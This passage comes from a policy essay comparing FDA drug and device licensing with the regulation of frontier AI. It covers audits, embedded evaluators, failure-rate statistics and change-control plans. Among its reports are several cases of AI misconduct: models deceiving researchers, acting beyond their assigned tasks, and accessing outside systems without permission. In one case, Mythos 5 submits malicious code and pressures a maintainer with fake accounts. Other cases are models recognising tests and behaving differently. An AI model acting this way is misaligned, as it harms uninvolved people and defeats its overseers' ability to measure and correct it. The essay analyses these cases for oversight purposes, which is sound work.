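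The FDA would first assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". It would then decide whether a product needed review before sale and, if so, conduct a shorter one. After release, the company would monitor how the product performed. Only nine companies, including Apple and Roche, took part, because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get special approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions.

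The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two tests of the idea. In the first, staff went back to applications the agency had already reviewed to consider whether a summary of an appraisal could replace some of the paperwork. In the second, they assembled mock applications from appraisals and shorter reviews to compare with the ordinary De Novo review of the same products, which still decided whether each product could go on sale.

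The FDA learned a good deal from the appraisals about how these companies worked. Data on how well a process performed over time was more informative than the written procedures alone. Staff collected 250 possible measures, including measures of complaints, defects and how often a company had to reverse an update.

Turning this knowledge into regulatory decisions was harder. The FDA had not set criteria before the first appraisals, because it did not want to restrict the design too early, and the results were too vague to support one. Short summaries of the appraisals raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not taken part. These reviewers needed either a full report or a plain statement that the company had passed, which they could accept without further review.

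The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. The agency could not yet even identify which low-risk devices needed only an appraisal. If the same holds for AI, vetting the developer would be least adequate for frontier models, which are new and potentially dangerous.

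The pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. The FDA could not require companies to provide extra information. It used the De Novo process for the pilot, and any new category created that way would also have covered similar products from companies it had never appraised. The agency concluded that the scheme was impractical without a new law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned of this problem early on and felt vindicated. Few products were available to test, so the pilot was too small to show whether well-run companies make safer software, which the whole approach assumes.

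### Safety frameworks and audits for AI developers

AI developers already face light process regulation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute also prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but it does not ensure that the promises are adequate.

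Illinois will go further under SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first for a US state. An auditor with access to internal records could check facts that a published framework doesn't include, such as whether the company tested the version of the model it released and who approved any exceptions.

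The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
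- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The internal team resembles a drug maker's quality control unit, but under the accord its job is to check controls, while a drug maker's unit has legal authority to reject a batch. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

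In December the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

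### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit may miss a decision that a company makes and reverses between visits. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let some outside evaluators work more closely with them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

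OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Access of this kind can expose errors in a company's own account. In November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the August report would have had little chance of discovering this.

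### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of the model's safety results, a decision the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

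This is good evidence that a company's own release gate can stop a commercially valuable model, even in a competitive market and without a regulator's veto, but weaker evidence that such gates are reliable. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a company can lower a standard it sets for itself. A single rejection also doesn't show whether other companies have approved unsafe models. In mid-November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

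The gate also depended on testing the finished model. OpenAI could have followed every step of a careful development process and still needed those tests to discover that the model deceived people. A good process therefore includes measuring how the model behaves, so regulating the process cannot entirely avoid the difficulties of measurement.

### A sound process can produce an unsafe model

Even perfect thalidomide tablets from a factory that followed every manufacturing rule would have caused birth defects. Good manufacturing practice helps ensure that each tablet matches its specification, while clinical trials test whether a drug with that specification is safe and effective. The FDA requires both for new drugs. The medical precedent therefore supports regulating the process in addition to approving the product, as does the Pre-Cert pilot.

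Process validation also works best when engineers know what causes defects. A tablet maker can measure how mixing time affects the dose. AI developers know much less about which training choices will make a model deceptive, so they cannot set limits on those choices with the same confidence. They also have less experience to learn from, because a frontier developer releases a few models a year and changes its methods between them, while a drug factory may make hundreds of similar batches.

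Supporters can reply that regulators already use process rules where they cannot estimate a failure rate. For example, the device software standard IEC 62304 ties the care required in development to the harm a fault could cause. Careful development may not make a model safe, but it gives the company more chances to notice that the model is unsafe.

Process rules can also apply before release, while a licence to sell would come too late. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Rules on how companies isolate their test systems might have helped prevent these incidents, but a regulator that examined only finished models would have had no part in doing so. Salvador's licensing scheme would also cover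 the period before release, but only by adding process rules to the licence.

### Auditors need a standard to audit against

If a company promises to test each model for "dangerous biological capabilities" before release, an auditor can confirm that it ran a test. Without an agreed standard, though, the auditor cannot determine whether the test was hard enough or what result should have stopped the release, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

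The accord's timetable has this problem because the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Those standards will also be internal, so each of the six companies could pass an audit against different standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, including third-party audits and comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state. The FDA had the same difficulty in the Pre-Cert pilot, even though its staff had long experience inspecting companies.

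One reply is that standards can develop from practice. The FDA began its appraisals without criteria so that it could learn which ones to use, and concluded that any permanent scheme would have to define them in advance. Auditors of AI companies could start by checking each company against its own framework, then compare the results and propose common requirements. The signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But they would be writing the rules for their own audits, and would have reason to choose ones they already meet. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing companies.

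### Developers can limit what evaluators publish

METR's November report also shows the limits of its access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. That may be a good reason, since spreading such methods could be dangerous, but the redactions left readers to take METR's word for its main conclusion.

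Medical regulators also keep some information confidential. The FDA's report on the Pre-Cert pilot describes its findings only in general terms, partly because the companies had supplied confidential information. But if FDA inspectors find serious violations in a drug factory, the agency can take the company to court even if the public never sees the evidence. METR's main power is to publish its findings, so redactions make its reviews a weaker check.

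A law could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to send their full reports to a regulator and publish a redacted version. The regulator could then judge whether each redaction was justified and investigate anything serious. It could also choose or approve the evaluators, who currently depend on the companies for access and may hesitate to criticise them. This would bring process regulation closer to how the FDA supervises device makers, who must now let inspectors read even their internal audits.

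## Whether a model's failure rate can be measured before release

A drug-style licence needs an estimate of how often a model will fail. Process rules also depend on measurement, since OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra only by testing the finished model. AI developers have one advantage over drug companies here, because they can generate millions of test conversations, while a drug company may spend years observing 3,000 patients.

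Suppose a developer runs ten million test conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in ten million. That bound is thousands of times tighter than the 0.2% a drug company can establish with 1,500 patients. But if people have a billion conversations with the model every day, the bound allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three billion test conversations without a failure.

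The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent, that they come from the same population as real ones, and that the developer recognises every failure, but none of these assumptions is safe for a language model.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Many safety tests use prompts that researchers chose because they tend to cause failures. These prompts expose weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to its failure rate in ordinary use. Similarly, a drug trial that enrolled only heavy drinkers would be a poor guide to the drug's effects on most patients.

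In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of forecast and actual failure rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader, itself a language model, checked the new replies for 20 kinds of failure. The share of replies with each failure became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

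| Failure | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts across several releases. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

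That result is less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more useful where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 such categories. It also did well at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For large changes in disallowed content, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. A regulator cares most about large changes but cannot know in advance which categories will have them.

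The forecasts in the table also date from April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out. Williams and colleagues registered a first set in March, before the release, then improved their method and revised the forecasts before looking at the real results. Like the revised forecasts, the March set was no more accurate overall than the old model's rates.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of the simulation error, but the study covered a series of fairly similar models. A model with new abilities might attract quite different requests, which old conversations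 would not include.

The data also left out business customers, developers who use the programming interface, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. An agent is harder to simulate because it acts on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Letting an untested model act on real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had another model imitate how these outside systems would respond. When that model had enough background information, a third model could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

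A regulator without access to private conversations would do worse. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had made public in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, but errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as a model misrepresenting what work it has completed. For agents, a regulator would probably need the power to demand recent data from the developer.

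### Every copy has the same flaw

Patients' bodies differ, so one patient's bad reaction to a drug does not mean the next patient will have it. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so if a wording makes the model fail for one user, it will probably make it fail for many others who use the same words.

In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4, a small open model, had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia. For the worst of 25 rewordings of the request, the estimate was 19%.

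This affects how informative a large test is. Suppose the developer gets its ten million conversations by running 10,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information. The developer then has only 10,000 trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day.

The truth usually lies between that extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the number of independent trials that a clustered sample is worth:

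effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one prompt are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With *ρ* = 0.1, the ten million conversations provide as much information as about 99,000 independent ones. The bound becomes about 3 in 100,000, a hundred times looser than the one from the simple calculation. A regulator should therefore care more about the variety of a developer's prompts than about the number of runs.

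Failures can also cluster in time. An average of 300 failures a day could mean 300 every day, or it could mean about 110,000 on a single day of the year, when a wording that triggers failures spreads online, and none on any other day. Both patterns would be equally acceptable under a limit on the average rate.

### What graders miss

Developers can't read ten million conversations, so they rely on automated graders. If a grader that catches 80% of failures finds none in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), an increase of a quarter. A developer could easily correct for this if it knew the grader's detection rate, but it usually has to estimate that rate from failures that people have already found, which may be the obvious ones.

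False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a failure and the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. In ten million conversations, the grader would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about 10 real failures at most. People would have to check the flagged conversations before anyone could use the count.

Checking forecasts against real use does not reveal every grading error. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a failure that the graders overlooked would be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate, and the forecast would still look accurate. Some failures, such as a model hiding its uncertainty, are also hard to detect without the model's written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning from the grader, errors in this category grew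 about threefold.

Developers can also miss failures by leaving relevant records out of a search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found only three of the four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models. The search had omitted the set of records containing the fourth, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed and found no other case as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but its result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

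### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pill in a clinical trial, a language model might behave better if a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

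A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also looked in GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. In a set of tests for scheming, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The simulated conversations came close to real use on both measures, which is a strong argument for building tests from real conversations. But real conversations contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that traditional tests are designed to create.

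### People who keep trying

An average failure rate describes ordinary users, who mostly are not looking for a failure. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
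| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Real attempts are not independent. People learn from unsuccessful attempts, which raises *p*. A developer may also notice the pattern and close the account, which limits *k*. Even so, the formula shows why a failure rate that seems low may offer little protection. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 1,000 attempts, *p* would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low for a single request would take about 300,000 trials without the model failing.

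The average failure rate over all users would barely change if a handful of people obtained dangerous help, although they might do most of the harm. A regulator would therefore need a separate figure for determined misuse, such as the chance that someone succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of failures that never appear in a test. A query can have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer even if every sampled answer was harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each test query and studied how the highest values grew as they added queries.

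Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it continues to halve each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure at all, yet it would contain a warning. In general, if *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that

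−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᶜ

for large *n*. It estimates the constants *C* and *c* from the ten riskiest test queries.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, which included smaller tests, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

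The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. If a model has a billion conversations a day, extrapolating from ten million test conversations to one day of use requires a factor of 100, but extrapolating to a year requires a factor of 36,500. The experiments also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that people would not adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling. They created a less safe version of a model, sampled its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Among 500 answers, about 50 would be harmful, and each would count as 0.001. The estimated rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 / 500,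 or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers among 500. In their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for a similar estimate.

The method Angell and colleagues used to estimate failure rates requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it without the developer's help. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000. They also predicted the worst risk among held-back requests well, but they had randomly split reworded versions of the same 309 requests between the held-back set and the rest. The held-back requests were therefore probably much more similar to the others than real users' requests would be.

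Other work from 2026 is at an earlier stage. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, but its experiments test how readable a model's stories are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* searches a model's internal activity, because text is hard to change in small steps.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

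A dangerous answer causes harm only if somebody can use it, and written tests do not show whether a beginner with a model can do the laboratory work. Frontier models have already outperformed experts on such tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the closest thing yet to a clinical trial of what beginners can do. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with help from AI models or with only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before learning which group each novice was in, and independent judges assessed the results.

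The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. 5.2% of the AI group completed them, compared with 6.6% of the other group. This is good evidence that high scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Across all the individual tasks, the best estimate was that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

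Trial results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released better ones. A drug stays the same after its trial, so the results remain relevant for decades. A regulator that required a trial like this for every frontier model would often get results for a model that people had stopped using. It could still run one occasionally to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can actually do.

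### Misconduct that researchers could replay

An AI agent can cause harm without being asked to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of these runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

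Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They cut the record off just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work, and let the model continue from there. The additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another program simulated the internet, so the model could not reach anyone.

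Mythos 5 attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the same situation. With about four or more additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. A regulator that relied on models' answers to such questions would have badly underestimated the rate of misconduct.

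Newer models are harder to assess. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

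These figures are real measurements, but only of what a model does once it is in a particular situation. The rate in ordinary use is

chance of the situation × chance of misconduct in that situation.

If one agent task in 100,000 led to a situation like this one, and a model attacked in 12% of those situations, there would be about 1.2 attacks per million tasks. The 1 in 100,000 is an invented figure, and the replays don't measure how often such situations arise. Developers could try to estimate that rate from records of real use, but some dangerous situations may be too rare to appear in them.

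### Which failures can have a stated rate

A regulator could set numerical limits for clearly defined failures that are fairly common in ordinary conversation, such as made-up facts or harassment. OpenAI says its simulation can estimate failure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages. To guard against a forecasting error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the regulator would have to reject any model whose forecast was more than a twentieth of the limit. That would also exclude many acceptable models, so a limit would work better if developers first made their simulations more accurate.

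For rarer failures, a regulator with access to the weights could estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed list of requests, and measure an agent's misconduct in a fixed set of situations. These measurements would help the regulator compare models or check whether a new version was worse than the last, but they would not give the failure rate in real use. Even the comparison could be misleading if a model detected that the situations were tests.

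Testing cannot provide a useful estimate of the rate of the most serious failures. If a model failed catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. At a billion conversations a day, the same model would fail about 100 times a day. The chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is even harder to estimate, and there may be no sound basis for assigning it a probability (Knightian uncertainty). A licence meant to prevent such disasters would have to be based on something other than a measured failure rate.

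## What exactly a licence for a general-purpose model would cover

A failure rate applies only to a particular product in a particular use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations about computer code and 1 of every 1,000 about medical symptoms. If 2% of conversations are medical and the rest are about code, it fails about 3 times in 100,000 overall. If the medical share rises to 10%, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. An unchanged model could therefore meet a limit of 5 in 100,000 one year and exceed it the next.

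### How intended use works

US drug and device law avoids this problem by tying each approval to an intended use. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the federal rule for devices, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's label. Regulators can infer that intent from what a company says, how it designed the product and how it sells it. The rule for drugs is almost identical.

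Intended use determines whether the FDA regulates a product. An app that encourages healthy habits is usually not a medical device, while one intended to diagnose a disease is. Intended use also determines what the maker must prove. The developer of IDx-DR had to show that its software detected diabetic retinopathy, but not that it detected other eye diseases. It also limits advertising, because promoting a product for an unapproved use can break the law. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a case about such promotion. Courts have since protected some truthful promotion of unapproved uses as free speech.

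A company can't always escape regulation by wording its label narrowly. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that the FDA usually takes a new device's intended use from the draft label, but can consider much more evidence once the device is on sale. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists internal company documents and a product's "well-known uses and abuses" as possible evidence.

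### Why doctors may prescribe off-label

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition or age group, or at a dose, that its label does not cover. This is called off-label use. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that 21% of office-based doctors' use of 160 drugs in the US in 2001 was off-label. They judged that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

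Doctors have this freedom because the FDA regulates products, while the states regulate doctors. There are practical reasons too. Companies seldom pay for a trial to add a use to the label of an old drug that competitors also sell. Children and people with rare diseases would have few treatments if doctors could prescribe only as the label says. A doctor also examines the patient, can stop the treatment, and can be sued or lose their licence for carelessness.

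Off-label use seems to be riskier than approved use, even with a doctor in charge. In a 2016 study of about 46,000 adults in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that adverse drug events were 44% more common with off-label use. They found no clear difference where strong evidence supported the off-label use. The patients may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that evidence about a specific use matters for safety, which strengthens the case for licensing.

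### One product with no prescriber

The device rule allows regulators to infer an intended use from a use the company knows about. It makes an exception for a company that merely knows that health care providers are prescribing or using its authorised device in an unapproved way. A similar exception would rarely help a chatbot's developer, because people decide for themselves whether to ask about a tax return or a rash, and usually no professional checks the answer. If AI law copied the rule, developers might have to prove their models safe for every popular use. But if regulators relied on the label alone, a phrase such as "general assistance" could cover everything.

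The FDA currently avoids this choice by regulating medical products and not the models behind them. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, explains that foundation models generally have no medical intended use, but that a product built on one may be a medical device. Even so, the product may go beyond its intended use. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up interactions between herbs and drugs. The agency would normally leave such an app alone because the risk is low, but a generative version with the same stated purpose might also tell the user to switch to a different combination, which is treatment advice.

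Critics of licensing have a strong argument that general-purpose models lack a clear intended use. However, AI developers have much better records of how people use their products than drug companies do. A regulator could define the population as the previous three months' conversations and set separate limits for medical, legal and other topics. The chatbot in the opening example would then face the same medical limit whether 2% or 10% of its conversations were medical.

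### Four things a regulator could license

A regulator could license the trained model's weights. Testers could measure the model's dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, and estimate how often it gives rare harmful answers, using methods that need access to the weights. The regulator could also act before anyone published the model. But testers would learn little about how often users encounter failures, because that also depends on what the developer adds to the model. Claude, for example, answered Cantor and colleagues' question about suicide directly far more often through the programming interface than through the app. Salvador's scheme deals with this by specifying where the developer may deploy the model.

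Another option is to license the model together with its safeguards and settings, including its standing instructions, filters and tools. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers a similar approach for medical devices. A developer could forecast this combination's failure rates by simulating its deployment, as OpenAI did. Such a licence would suit a consumer app, because one company controls every part of the app. The licence would not cover business customers who write their own instructions, or anyone who has obtained the weights.

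If the regulator licensed each deployment, such as a bank's customer service assistant or a school's tutor, it could get evidence about real users and outcomes. But many small organisations would need licences, and most would know little about the model. Under the FDA's proposal, device makers could refer in their applications to confidential information that model developers had given the agency. Hall Render explains that the information might include training data sources, known failures and commitments about updates, but that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use.

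Separate licences could also hide a shared flaw. Suppose 10,000 organisations each use the same model for 1,000 conversations a day, and it fails once in a million conversations. It would fail about ten times a day in total, but each organisation would see a failure only about once every three years.

Finally, a regulator could license each high-risk use, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Carpenter and Ezell note that the EU's AI Act requires advance assessments for high-risk deployments. A narrow use can be tested with methods that device regulators already know, such as measuring sensitivity and comparing the system with clinicians, and its benefits are easier to measure. But patients could still ask an unlicensed general chatbot the same questions, and might do so more often if licensing made specialised chatbots expensive. This approach would also miss malicious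 uses, such as helping to build a weapon, because nobody would apply for a licence for them.

What should be licensed therefore depends on the harm. Licensing high-risk uses works best when the concern is error rates, which supports the AI Now Institute's view that the FDA's methods fit finished applications. Salvador's position is stronger for dangerous abilities that a thief or a determined user could exploit, because those abilities belong to the trained model. The critics are right that neither kind of licence could show that a model is safe for everything people do with it.

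### When a changed product needs new approval

A licence also needs a rule for when a product has changed so much that the old evidence no longer applies. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it adds a new use to the label or makes a major manufacturing change, but can report minor changes once a year. It can also strengthen a safety warning immediately, while the agency reviews the new wording.

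The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that substantially changes the intended use. The maker of a device with premarket approval generally needs permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Companies usually document smaller changes in their own records.

These rules are awkward for AI software, which may improve whenever its maker retrains it. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which let a maker get approval for certain future changes when it applies to sell the device. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

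### How a change plan works

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

The maker first describes the planned changes. The FDA wants them to be few, specific and testable, and they must stay within the device's intended use. Here, the maker would retrain the software on more data to cut false alarms, without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity. It would also state how often it will update the software, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

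The second part, the test protocol, covers how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. The maker must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass marks in advance. If an update fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must not release the update.

The maker compares each update with the original device as well as the latest version, because small losses can add up. Suppose the software starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each update is allowed to lose up to two percentage points. If the maker compared each monthly update only with the one before, sensitivity could fall to 66% within a year. Comparing each update with the original keeps sensitivity at about 88% or higher.

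In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. For example, retraining might reduce false alarms overall but make the software less accurate for a patient group that is rare in the new data.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without another application. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the government can go to court to seize it. In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

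UpDoc's diabetes app has an authorised plan. The plan is practical because a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so each test of the calculation has a known right answer. A plan for a language model that chose the dose itself would be much harder to write. Hall Render notes that makers of generative AI devices may struggle to specify their changes fully in advance. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that keeps learning.

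### A plan for monthly model updates

Suppose that a developer has a licence for a consumer chatbot, including its safeguards and settings, and wants to update it every month. A plan might look like this:

| Change | Approve in advance? | Tests | What would require a new application |
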